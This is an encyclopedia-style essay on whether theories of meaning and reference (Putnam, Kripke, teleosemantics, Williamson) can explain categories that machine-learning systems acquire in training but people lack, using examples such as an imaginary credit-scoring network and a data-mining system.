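# Meaning and reference of machine-learned categories that people do not share

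## What it means for a machine to have a category that people lack

Machine-learning systems sort their inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, loan applicants into good and bad risks, or stretches of text into whatever kinds help to predict the next word. People choose some of these categories in advance, while others arise in training, and people may have no concept for some of the latter. Philosophers of language have long asked what gives a word or a thought its meaning, nearly always with human speakers in mind. It is an open question whether their theories can also explain what a machine's own categories mean, or need to be widened or replaced.

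In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever describe a thought experiment. Average lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so investigators give a data-mining system everything they have, including medical records, weather patterns, economic indicators, crime reports, court rulings, social media activity and GPS traffic data. The system looks for significant patterns and returns a crucial factor, along with some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. These may share something ordinary, such as a parasite that thrives in certain weather. But perhaps no word or phrase that people have picks out what they share, even though the factor is real and is shortening lives. Whether trained models in fact contain such categories is a separate, empirical question.

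### How training produces a category that nobody chose

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the categories down. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gives a few lines of code that test whether 5009 is prime. The program divides 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor, and prints its result. The output is about primes because a prime is a number with no such divisor, and anyone who can read the code can see this.

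A neural network cannot be read this way. The same book describes an imaginary one, SmartCredit, which scores a bank customer called Lucie. It has ten layers of 128 small units ("neurons"). Each unit applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer through connections of differing strengths ("weights"). The network has about 150,000 of these connections. It takes in Lucie's finances, personal details and social media history as a list of some 100,000 integers and outputs a score between 1 and 1000. Lucie scores 550 and does not get her mortgage.

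Training sets the weights. The designers start with millions of old cases, each with the score that a human assessor gave it at the time. They run a case through the network, compare the output with the assessor's score and compute an error. An algorithm then works out which small changes to the weights would have made the error smaller, and makes them. They repeat this with case after case until the outputs mostly match the assessors' scores.

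The designers have specified the inputs, the target scores and the rule for adjusting weights, but not what any unit in the middle of the network should respond to. Suppose a certain mixture of online groups, recent addresses and card payments goes with low scores in the old files. A pattern of weights that responds to this mixture will reduce the error, so training will tend to keep it, even if nobody has ever thought of such people as a group. When Lucie points to a unit in the middle and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank can only tell her that the number means nothing by itself.

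In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. They expect many of the models' internal distinctions to be familiar to people, because the models train mostly on human writing. But they find no equivalent reason to expect that every distinction that helps prediction will be familiar.

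A *learned category* is a way of sorting inputs that a system acquired in training and that affects what it does. It is an *unshared category* if no human concept, simple or compound, matches it. A category that is new to people therefore still counts as shared if they can build it from concepts they already have. Pierucci and colleagues point out that someone who has never encountered a mermaid can understand the concept by combining those of a human and a fish.

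One way to find such a category is to look for *features*, as researchers who study the insides of networks usually do. The activity of a layer of 128 neurons at a given moment is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a 128-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or pattern in that space that researchers treat as a unit of representation. It need not be a single neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The usual hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions almost at right angles to one another, which lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons.

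A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on this internal activity. They record the activity produced by labelled inputs, such as true and false sentences, and train the probe to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries some information that correlates with the label, but that information may not be about the labelled property itself. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, found that some probes for truth had often responded to properties that merely accompanied truth in the training sentences. Because a probe needs labelled inputs, researchers can only use one to look for a category that someone can already label.

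A *sparse autoencoder* finds features in a network's activity without using labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activity from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. People then look through the inputs that activate each feature and try to say what they have in common. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when the inputs all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but sometimes nobody can think of one and the feature is identified only by its number.

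Such a feature can still be useful to science. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish *designation*, reliably picking out an internal state, from *interpretation*, saying what it represents. Researchers might know exactly where a state occurs, when it is active and how suppressing it changes the output, without knowing what it represents.

### Content, reference and what fixes them

The *content* of a word, an output or a state is what it says or represents. Cappelen and Dever compare a left sock that Alan Turing wore with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sentence has content because it represents the world as being a certain way, while the sock is not about anything and cannot be true or false. *Reference* is the relation between a word or state and the thing or property it stands for, as the name "Paris" stands for the city.

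Two phrases can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* takes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Assume that all animals with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa. Then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" have the same *extension*, the things they in fact apply to. They differ in *intension*, the rule for what each would apply to in every possible case, because there might have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys. This makes it hard to work out what a machine's category means, since a record of how the machine has sorted cases so far gives only part of the category's extension, and a great many intensions fit that record.

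*Metasemantics* is the theory of what makes words or states have the content they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant community. She can record which acts count as rude, and she can also ask what it is about these people that makes those the rules among them. The second question is the analogue of metasemantics. Lucie asks both kinds of question about her score of 550. The bank can easily tell her that it measures her creditworthiness, but has much more trouble explaining what makes the number mean that.

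*Externalism* is a family of answers to this harder question, which hold that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings and history, not only on what is in the thinker's head. On this view, someone who has spent her life drinking and washing in water has beliefs about water, while someone whose brain has the same organisation but who has lived with a different clear liquid has beliefs about that liquid. The best-known arguments for externalism typically describe physically identical people who have different thoughts in different surroundings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*. If externalists are right about machines too, a complete description of a network's weights may not be enough to determine the content of its states.

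### Three bearers of meaning

Someone who asks what a machine's category means may be asking about an internal state, an output or a word. In the lifespan example, the internal state is a pattern of activity inside the data-mining system that occurs for the patients, the birds and the high-pressure system. The output might be a flag against a record or a printed label. The word is the name that epidemiologists looking for the factor will eventually need for it.

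Philosophers and engineers both tend to shift from discussing one of these to discussing another, which is risky because their contents can differ. A familiar output may not have a familiar content. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a controversial piece of metasemantics to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. The words could mean something else when the machine produces them. Conversely, an internal state might be wholly unfamiliar even though it contributes, along with thousands of others, to a credit score that any bank clerk understands. The epidemiologists' word can also change its meaning. If they apply it to every patient with a certain rash, and the rash only sometimes accompanies the factor, the word may come to name a symptom instead of the factor.

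The term "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability by a philosopher, shows that influential papers use it both for things inside a network, such as directions in its activity, and for things in the world, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Philosophers of cognitive science call the inner item the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. It is safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle, because researchers can then say they have found a feature without claiming to know what it represents, or even that it represents anything.

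### Four grades of unfamiliarity

A category can be unfamiliar to people in more than one way, and some kinds of unfamiliarity don't make it hard to understand. Cappelen and Dever begin with a disease that nobody has yet detected. It lacks only a name, since doctors know what diseases are and would soon name this one once they detected it. Ordinary languages often differ in a similar way. Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English uses "blue" for both, yet English speakers easily grasp the distinction. A category of this kind is easy to name and hardly counts as unshared.

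Causal factors are more problematic when they cut across "disease", "violence" and the other headings under which people look for causes. Such factors are oddly drawn, though people might still learn them. The standard example of an oddly drawn predicate is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. In the version that the teaching text *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* uses, an object is *grue* if and only if it is green and has been observed before now, or blue and has not been observed before now. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems a good reason to believe that all emeralds are green. But those emeralds are also all grue, and if all emeralds are grue, then the unexamined ones are blue. So a generalisation can fit all the evidence without the evidence supporting it.

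Whether a predicate looks like a compound depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound of green and blue. If "bleen" is defined by swapping the two colours in the definition of "grue", then "green" can be defined as grue if observed before now and bleen if not.

Grue is a category people can share, since one English sentence defines it, but it serves here as a model for categories they lack. A *grue-like predicate* seems to people to join unrelated conditions, though there may be a clear rule for applying it. A machine's grue-like category would come without a defining sentence, so people would have to learn it from examples, much as they learn to recognize a style of painting before they can describe it.

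Cappelen and Dever allow for a category whose intension people could not grasp from any collection of facts about its extension. Even after seeing thousands of instances, people would be unable to classify new cases as the machine does. Such a category is hard to illustrate, but Pierucci and colleagues come close with a hypothetical feature. It is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal rule that reads differently once its exception is known, a computer program whose result depends on a branch near the end, and a picture whose apparent subject proves to be background. "An expectation overturned" more or less fits all five, but the feature might track something more exact. The examples do not settle whether people could learn the more exact category with practice or could never learn it, and in a real case it might be very hard to tell slow learning from impossibility.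 Even an unlearnable category of this sort is still a predicate, which sorts things into those that have the feature and those that lack it, and people can look for the nearest concept of their own.

In the last grade, the machine's contents have unfamiliar logical parts. Human languages refer to objects, ascribe properties to them, and build complex claims with words like "not", "and" and "every". Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that can redesign its own methods in search of better representations. It adopts projections that are less and less natural to people, represents space in a non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. Eventually nobody can recognise the result as a map. Nothing in it need function as a predicate, so one could no longer ask which things its categories apply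 to. Cappelen and Dever claim only that such a thing is possible, and they call much of their discussion exploratory.

Undetected diseases pose no problem for any theory of meaning. Philosophers disagree about which grades beyond these a machine could reach and which would require new theory. The most conservative position is that existing theories of reference already cover unshared categories, since a word can stand for a kind of thing that its users can't describe. A second is that those theories are broadly right but rely on peculiarities of human speakers, so philosophers must generalise them before applying them even to a familiar output such as Lucie's 550. A third, more radical position is that machines may need a different account of meaning altogether, because what fixes content in them may be quite unlike what fixes it in people. A fourth is that there is no meaning to explain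 at the far end of the scale, because a state that nobody could interpret has no content, even if researchers can reliably designate it.

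## The view that existing theories of reference already cover such categories

People talked about water and gold for thousands of years before anyone could say what makes something water or gold. Other metals sometimes passed their tests for gold, but on the usual philosophical account their word referred to the same metal as ours does. Defenders of the conservative position think people could refer to a machine's category in the same way.

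This view relies on externalist theories from the 1970s. The New Statesman (2025) quotes Sawyer on how far philosophers have come to agree: "We're all externalists now". She treats the Twin Earth thought experiment as the moment when the discipline shifted.

### Twin Earth and the elm

The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised the Twin Earth thought experiment to attack two assumptions he found in nearly all earlier theories of meaning. One was that knowing what a word means consists of being in a certain psychological state, and the other was that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

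Twin Earth is a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, and can't be told apart from water at normal temperatures and pressures. The English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first think the word meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

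Putnam then considers 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry for such an analysis. Oscar, an English speaker on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam claims that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his duplicate's applied to XYZ, although nothing in either man's mind accounted for the difference. Their scientists discovered about fifty years later that the two had been talking about different liquids.

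One might object that in 1750 "water" applied to anything watery and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies by looking at what happens when someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The speaker means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question of fact, which may take any amount of science to settle. So an Earth speaker of 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" was mistaken by a standard that his own word already set. The rule is that, for every possible world W and everything x in W,

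*x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.*

The local liquid fixes the intension of "water", even for cases that nobody has ever considered. If the word were not tied to that liquid, it would stand in each world for whatever liquid people there called "water". Since the nature of the sample determines the intension, a speaker need not choose between the many intensions that fit the sample.

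In another well-known example, Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he relied on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He thought a word was less like a hammer, which one person can use, than like a steamship, which needs a crew.

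### Naming from a sample

Saul Kripke reached similar conclusions by considering proper names in his January 1970 lectures, which became the book *Naming and Necessity*. A baby's parents name him and talk about him, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. Someone who hears the name "Feynman" refers to Feynman when he uses it, even if all he knows is that the man is a famous physicist. He only has to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he heard it from. If he names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he likes the sound, he starts a new chain. Kripke presented this as a better picture of reference than the older ones but declined to call it a theory.

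Kripke then extends the picture to kinds. He imagines someone introducing "gold" as the substance found in those items over there, or in almost all of them. "Almost all" allows for some fool's gold among the items, which people will throw out when they learn more. The features by which people recognise gold do not define it. If an atmospheric illusion around gold mines had made a blue metal look yellow, people who discovered this would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Similarly, an animal that looked just like a tiger but had the insides of a reptile would not be a tiger.

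People can also introduce such a word by using an effect instead of a sample. They identified heat by a sensation it causes, and electricity as the cause of certain experimental effects. The effect picks out the phenomenon, but the word stands for the phenomenon itself, which could have existed without that effect.

### A new word for a learned category

Suppose the epidemiologists in the lifespan example call the crucial factor "trell". Their samples are the instances that the data-mining system returned. They can stipulate that something is a case of trell if it is of the same kind as all, or almost all, of these samples. The word will then still refer to trell even if the system included one patient by mistake. Journalists who learn the word from the epidemiologists will also use it to refer to trell, even if they have never seen the samples.

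A word is of little use unless someone or something can sort new cases, and here only the machine can. Putnam's experts were people, but his argument does not obviously require that, and his speakers of 1750 referred to water without any experts on it. He did require ordinary speakers to know a word's *stereotype*, the conventional idea of a typical member of the kind. A man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", because he lacks that idea. But some stereotypes contain very little. The stereotype of molybdenum may be just that it is a metal, so the stereotype of trell could be just that it shortens lives.

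Whether "trell" would work like "gold" depends on its users. According to New Books Network's summary of Cohnitz and Haukioja's *Foundations for Metasemantics* (2025), the two philosophers argue that a speaker's own dispositions decide whether externalism is true of her words. These include dispositions to revise how she uses a word when she learns something new. If the epidemiologists would stop calling a case trell on learning that it differed underneath from the others, the word names an underlying kind. If they would go on using it for whatever the machine flagged, it means something closer to "flagged by this machine", which is a concept people already have.

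### Which kind the samples belong to

The stipulation depends heavily on the words "same kind". The contents of a glass can be classified as H2O, a liquid, a drink or something that fits in a glass, so the speaker must name the stuff as a liquid, say, and not as a drink. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, after the Latin for "as".

*Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of lecture notes on Kripke's book, shows what a solution requires. Kripke had called both names and kind words "rigid", meaning that they stand for the same thing in every possible world. According to the notes, this is hard to apply to a word like "cat", since different worlds contain different cats and some contain none. The notes instead derive much the same result from the sample, provided that the speaker has a type of kind in mind, such as chemical kinds, and that nothing belongs to more than one kind of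 that type. If the sample is then H2O, "water" names the chemical kind H2O, and water could not have been anything else.

Peter Geach had raised a similar difficulty for proper names. Any act of pointing is ambiguous, so someone who names Nixon by pointing has to add "that man", or hearers might take "Nixon" to name a nose. *Naming and Necessity* takes no position on this but offers some replies. The added noun may be wrong, as when people name a planet thinking it is a star. Later speakers also do not seem to need the noun. A mathematician's wife who overhears her husband muttering "Nancy" may wonder whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group (a mathematical structure), but Kripke does not think this makes her reference indefinite.

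These replies help people who borrow a word more than they help the person who introduces it. Someone naming water can use the noun "liquid", and someone naming tigers can use "animal". The only nouns that cover a patient, a flock of birds and a weather system are ones like "thing", which are too broad to help. Putnam's explanation of sameness adds another difficulty, because he says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance is relative to our interests. He thinks it depends on the context whether a tiger-like animal from Mars with a silicon-based chemistry would be a tiger. With an unshared category, training made some similarities matter more than others, and people may have no idea which ones.

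The conservative's best reply is to name trell by its effect, as people did with heat and electricity. Trell is then whatever the samples have in common that is shortening lives. This rules out many candidates, but perhaps not enough. If the cause were a parasite that thrives in certain weather, the name could reasonably apply to either the parasite or the weather. The reply also does not help with a category like SmartCredit's mixture of online groups, addresses and card payments, which may not cause anything in particular.

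Alternatively, the epidemiologists could say that "trell" covers whatever resembles the samples in the respect the system is sensitive to. But this only helps if there is a fact about which respect that is. If there is, the word would get its reference from the content of the machine's state, which a theory of words does not explain.

### Categories with no hidden nature

A learned category may have no underlying structure, like the atomic structure of gold, that can settle what belongs to it when people disagree. Putnam discussed this possibility. If the liquids we call "water" had turned out to share only their appearance, having enough of that appearance would have made something water. Some diseases, unlike tuberculosis, have turned out to be clusters of symptoms with no common cause. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but quite different chemistry.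 According to Kripke, when a sample turns out to be a mix of very different things, people may say there are two kinds of the thing or give up the word.

Existing theories do allow for kinds without a hidden nature, but they define those kinds by familiar observable features. People can identify water by its look and taste because they can perceive both. The members of an unshared category may have no common appearance that people can detect, and if they have no common structure either, only the machine's response unites them. A word for whatever produces that response would then just mean "flagged by this machine".

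A category that seems new might also turn out to be one already known. Kripke describes investigators who take some items for a new kind because a faulty observation seemed to rule out a known kind. When they find the mistake, they will say that the new kind does not exist, even though their sample was uniform. If trell turned out to be a known pollutant that bad records had hidden, the epidemiologists would probably say that trell does not exist.

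If separately trained systems all arrived at the same category, that would be some evidence that the category is a real kind. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that such systems organise what they represent in similar ways. In a study they cite, Schnaus and colleagues took a vision model and a language model and matched images to words using only each model's internal geometry. With no labelled pairs, they classified 51.1 per cent of a standard set of images correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. But the studies in the review mostly concern objects, words and smells that people can already name. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the common structure may come from the algorithms, or from the human conditions on Earth under which all the data arose. Agreement between systems could therefore reflect only a shared source, and not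 a real kind.

### What a state was selected to track

The conservative needs a different theory for internal states, because nobody fixed the content of the state inside the data-mining system by a baptism, and the state did not inherit its content from an earlier speaker. The obvious candidate is *teleosemantics*, which holds that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on why evolution or learning kept the state.

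The usual example is a frog. Frogs have the eyes, brains and tongues they do partly because these helped their ancestors catch flies. So when a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's main proponents, adds that having a function is not enough for representation, since hearts have functions but represent nothing. A state represents something if it does its job through a mapping between itself and the world. For example, a bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is, so the dance is incorrect if there is no nectar at the place it indicates.

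On this theory, a state can have content without anyone interpreting it. Bees' dances had content before any human understood them, and an unshared category could too. Training keeps patterns of weights because of their effects, much as natural selection keeps eyes. If it kept a pattern because the pattern responded to trell, the resulting state represents trell, whatever concepts people have. This is probably the conservative's most promising argument, but it depends on what the training rewarded. SmartCredit's training rewarded agreement with human assessors, so its states may have been tracking a type of customer or only the assessors' habits.

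Teleosemantics is harder to apply to language models. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) examines an attempt by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who set two conditions for a state to have content. It must have a suitable causal connection to the thing it represents, and the system's history must have given it a function that involves the world. They think language models meet the first condition. A model is connected to Aristotle only through texts, as we are. It is more doubtful that models meet the second condition, because in *pre-training*, the long first phase of training, a model just learns to predict missing words. Grindrod points out that it could do this very well for an artificial language whose words stood for nothing.

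Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for other sources of the function. People may later *fine-tune* a model by rewarding it for true answers. A prompt that contains a worked example may set a standard of correctness. A model might also infer the rules of a game such as noughts and crosses from records of play. Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can give a model's states their content, because it adds relatively little to abilities that come mainly from pre-training. This objection is not strong, because teleosemantics ties content to what a state was selected for, and a brief period of selection can confer a function as well as a long one. His artificial language is more of a problem for the view, since it shows that success at prediction is not enough for reference to the world. But it leaves open whether a model trained on English, where the facts affect which words people write, acquires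 states whose function is to track those facts.

### What a language model can borrow

Grindrod asks whether a model's outputs are meaningful uses of words, and he answers with two theories of language. He thinks it is a mistake to start with internal states.

One such theory comes from Gareth Evans, a critic of Kripke's account. Evans worried about cases such as one in which two babies are mixed up shortly after they are named. Everyone who learns the names intends to keep their reference, but each name seems to end up standing for the other child. In his later work he held that a name belongs to a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing directly, can recognise it and can add to the information. *Consumers* rely on what producers supply, as everyone now does when talking about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that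 language models are consumers and never producers. As evidence that they have stored the right sort of information, he cites promising early results from tests in which models such as BERT and GPT-2 had to classify the type of thing a name in a text stood for.

Evans also required a speaker to intend to join a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to settle which George Smith a model's sentence is about. He mentions a proposal that later events, such as the rest of the conversation, can settle this.

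The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which applies teleosemantics to words. People keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function. A particular use can inherit that function without any special intention behind it. Grindrod argues that a language model learns from a huge record of this history and produces a word partly because of the function the word has served, unlike an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence.

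If either argument works, a language model's output "Lucie is high risk" means that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever warned that this conclusion requires controversial metasemantics, and Grindrod has offered two accounts that would support it. SmartCredit's score of 550 might get its meaning in a similar way, because the network learned to continue a scoring practice that human assessors began.

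Both arguments, however, depend on an existing language, as Grindrod stresses. An unshared category has no word in that language, no producers who can recognise its members and no history of use. The number 13,483, output by a unit in the middle of SmartCredit, does not belong to any practice. Existing theories of language therefore work best for outputs that people already understand, which leaves unfamiliar internal states to be explained by teleosemantics.

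Even if teleosemantics succeeds there, the machine's state and the human word for it may differ in content. Suppose nearly all the samples of trell contain a certain toxin. On Kripke's account, "trell" may then name the toxin, and the few samples without it would not count as trell, just as fool's gold in a pile of gold samples is not gold. On Millikan's account, the state represents whatever training selected it to track, which could be something broader that includes those few samples. The epidemiologists could then talk about the toxin without knowing what the machine's category means.

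## The view that theories made for human speakers must be generalised

Grindrod could apply Evans's account of names to language models only by dropping the requirement that a speaker intends to join a naming practice. Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories generally need such changes before they can apply to machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* they call these theories *anthropocentric*, because philosophers developed them for people and built in facts about people that could have been otherwise. Kripke's account, for instance, relies on what speakers perceive and intend, and teleosemantics usually appeals to natural selection. SmartCredit has no senses, may have no intentions and did not evolve, so its outputs refer to nothing if these details are essential to reference.

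Cappelen and Dever think the human details in these theories are inessential. They propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means asking what each human detail contributes to reference and then looking for something in the machine that makes the same contribution. In the same way, someone who knew only birds might define a wing as a feathered forelimb, and would have to reconsider what wings do for birds after seeing an aeroplane.

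They keep the externalist part of the theories, which seems right for neural networks. Suppose engineers in a hospital trained a network to grade tumours and happened to arrive at exactly SmartCredit's weights. An output of 550 from the hospital's network would be about a tumour, and the same output from SmartCredit would be about a bank customer, though nobody could tell the two networks apart by inspecting them.

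Lucie wants to complain that the bank's system was wrong about her, but it can only be wrong if its output represents her as having some property. This is an objection to Alfred, the book's imaginary sceptic, who thinks that people who build AI systems have nothing to learn from philosophers about content.

### What makes the output mean "high risk"

Suppose SmartCredit prints "high risk" next to Lucie's name. This output correlates with a real risk that the customer will not repay, with low scores from human assessors, and perhaps with the mixture of online groups, recent addresses and card payments that the network responds to. Correlation alone cannot make the output mean one of these and not the others. It also cannot explain how the output could be false. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without a fire is not a false statement, whereas the output is false if it means that Lucie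 is high risk and she is not. A theory of the output's content has to explain why its truth depends on risk and not on one of the other properties.

Cappelen and Dever begin with the first stage of Kripke's account, in which someone *anchors* a word to a thing or a sample. When people do this, much of the connection between the word and particular things comes from perception and intention. SmartCredit has such a connection through its training files. The bank recorded whether real customers made their payments, and those records helped to shape the weights that now produce the label.

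The second stage, in which other speakers pick up the word, also has a counterpart in training. Human assessors were already using "high risk" to mean high risk when they scored the old cases. A person who picked up the phrase from them would intend to use it in the same way. SmartCredit may be unable to intend anything, but training made its labels mostly agree with the assessors'. This partly substitutes for that intention, since it ties the later use of the label to the earlier one.

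On this account, the output can mean high risk even if the network relies entirely on the mixture of groups, addresses and payments. The network uses the mixture only to recognise risky customers, as people use colour to recognise gold. Lucie could fit the mixture perfectly and still be a safe borrower. The output would then be false, and she could say so without knowing anything about the middle layers.

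The two stages can give different results. Suppose that the assessors were prejudiced against people who had recently moved house and gave low scores to thousands of them who were safe. If SmartCredit inherited the phrase from the assessors, its output still means high risk, and many of the training labels were false. But if training anchored the label afresh to the customers in the files, the sample may consist largely of people who had recently moved house, and the output might mean something closer to "recently moved house". Inheritance gives the more sensible result for Lucie. An unshared category has no earlier word to inherit, so its label can only be anchored afresh, which raises the *qua* problem.

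To explain the name "Lucie", Cappelen and Dever also use the theory of *mental files*, on which a thinker collects information about an individual in something like a folder. The folder is about that individual because the information arrives through the thinker's relation to them, not because they fit its contents. A bank also keeps files on its customers. If a clerk accidentally adds some of another customer's records to Lucie's file, the score may still be about Lucie, because most of the information came from her. This is much less clear if nearly all of it came from the other customer.

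Even if "Lucie" and "high risk" both have meanings, they might just be two items on a list. To make a claim, the system must apply "high risk" to Lucie, which philosophers call *predication*. On one prominent view, predication is an act that a thinker performs. It is unclear what would count as such an act in SmartCredit, so Cappelen and Dever explain predication by function instead, generalising teleosemantics so that a system's function need not come from evolution. Designers built SmartCredit to sort customers, and training kept the weights that sorted them as the assessors had. The printed line therefore has the function of placing Lucie in a group, and it performs that function badly if she does not belong there.

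Cappelen and Dever use function only to explain predication. If they also used it to explain the meaning of "high risk", they would face the earlier worry that the label's function is only to match the assessors' habits. The Kripkean account avoids this worry because the assessors' own words were about risk.

The result combines a causal account of the predicate, a mental-files account of the name and a functional account of what joins them. This is fine in principle, since the parts of a sentence do different things. But a philosopher who can choose a theory for each part, and how much of it to abstract away, has a lot of freedom. With enough abstraction, even tree rings are anchored to past rainfall, because it shaped them, yet few people would say that tree rings make claims about rainfall. Cappelen and Dever need a way to tell when a generalisation has gone too far.

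### Whose knowledge the right interpretation maximises

*Meta-metasemantics* is the theory of why certain facts, rather than others, fix content. Cappelen and Dever take their main idea here from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed in 2007 that the correct account of reference is the one that attributes the most knowledge to the people whose words or thoughts it interprets.

Williamson's proposal competes with the older idea that a good interpretation makes people's beliefs mostly true. Suppose a man at a party sees a stranger and decides, from her face alone, that she is a Danish surgeon with three sons. He is wrong on every count, but a woman in Aarhus whom he has never met happens to fit the description exactly. If the best interpretation were the one that made the most beliefs true, his thoughts might be about the woman in Aarhus, which is clearly the wrong answer. His beliefs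 would then be true by luck, and he would know nothing. If his thoughts are about the stranger, he at least knows that she is in the room and what she is wearing, so Williamson's principle gives the right result.

This principle is harder to apply to SmartCredit, which may not know anything. Kim (2024) notes in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* that Cappelen and Dever reply that what the AI knows is not what we care about. They apply the principle to an output's consumers instead of its producer, so the best account of what SmartCredit's outputs mean is the one that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret them, such as the bank's staff.

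The shift fits how people use these systems. A bank buys SmartCredit to find out about its customers, and it would learn little if the outputs were about the weather in Aarhus. The shift also helps limit abstraction, because a theory would score badly if it assigned contents nobody could learn anything from.

But the principle does not clearly favour "high risk". Suppose that of every 100 customers SmartCredit labels "high risk", 70 are high risk, while assessors would have given the label to 95. If the output means that the customer is high risk, the staff will form 30 false beliefs in every 100, and such an unreliable source probably doesn't give them knowledge even when it is right. If the output means that an assessor would call the customer high risk, the staff can learn something from it nearly every time, but what they learn is less useful to a bank. So anyone who applies the principle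 needs to say how to weigh the amount of knowledge against its importance, because "maximise" does not settle this.

Cappelen and Dever can avoid this problem because they use the principle to choose a theory of what fixes content, not the content of each output. The theory that machines inherit the meanings of human labels might give people the most knowledge across all the systems they use, even if another interpretation would give them more in SmartCredit's case. That theory would then apply to SmartCredit too, and the system's output "high risk" would mean high risk.

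This reply assumes that there are two levels, which Eklund doubts in *AI and Alien Languages*. He sees no reason to call the principle meta-metasemantic, since it could be a very general claim about what determines meaning, from which narrower claims about particular languages follow. Cappelen and Dever accept an endless series of levels, where one can always ask why the facts at one level fix the facts at the level below, and say that only human limits stop people from investigating them all. Eklund replies that if each level determined the next, the meaning of a word would rest on an infinite chain of dependence, which many philosophers think impossible. He prefers to say that the theory of human language is a special case of a general theory, and a general claim does not *make* its special cases true in the sense that metasemantics needs.

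If Eklund is right, the proposed solution faces a problem, because a narrower theory that follows from the principle cannot disagree with it about SmartCredit. Defenders of the Kripkean account would then have to show that "high risk" gives the bank more knowledge than "an assessor would say high risk", or give up either the account or the principle.

Kim argues from the principle that, if Cappelen and Dever's theory is correct, the outputs of large language models currently mean nothing. Kim's main example is GPT-4. The credit figures could lead to such a result if a system were so unreliable that nobody gained knowledge from it under any interpretation, since every interpretation would then score zero and none would be best.

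It would be strange, though, if meaning depended so heavily on accuracy. People understand a bad weather forecaster when he says that it will rain, and they could not call him unreliable if they didn't. Using the principle to choose theories for whole classes of systems would help here too, because GPT-4 could then use "rain" with its ordinary meaning even if its own statements about rain gave nobody any knowledge. Kim's conclusion is therefore a serious problem mainly for someone who applies the principle to one system at a time.

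### When the consumers lack the concept

Lucie's bank already has the concept of risk, but the epidemiologists in the lifespan example do not have the concept of trell. If the data-mining system flags a new patient, the flag could mean either that the patient is a case of trell or that something about the patient's condition tends to shorten lives.

The epidemiologists can believe the second claim, and can know it if the system is reliable. They can't believe the first in any ordinary way, because they don't know what trell is. So the first interpretation seems to give them no knowledge, and the principle favours the second. It will likewise favour a familiar concept whenever people lack the unfamiliar one and the familiar one fits the outputs fairly well. Cappelen and Dever's shift thus makes it difficult for any output to have an unshared content, whatever goes on in the machine. This would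 be an odd basis for concluding that machines have no such contents, since the argument depends on what people can know and doesn't examine the machines.

Williamson's original version does not have this consequence. If the data-mining system could know things, it might know the most under the interpretation that assigns trell. Cappelen and Dever stopped appealing to the producer's knowledge to avoid asking whether a machine knows anything, but that question is hard to avoid when people do not share the category.

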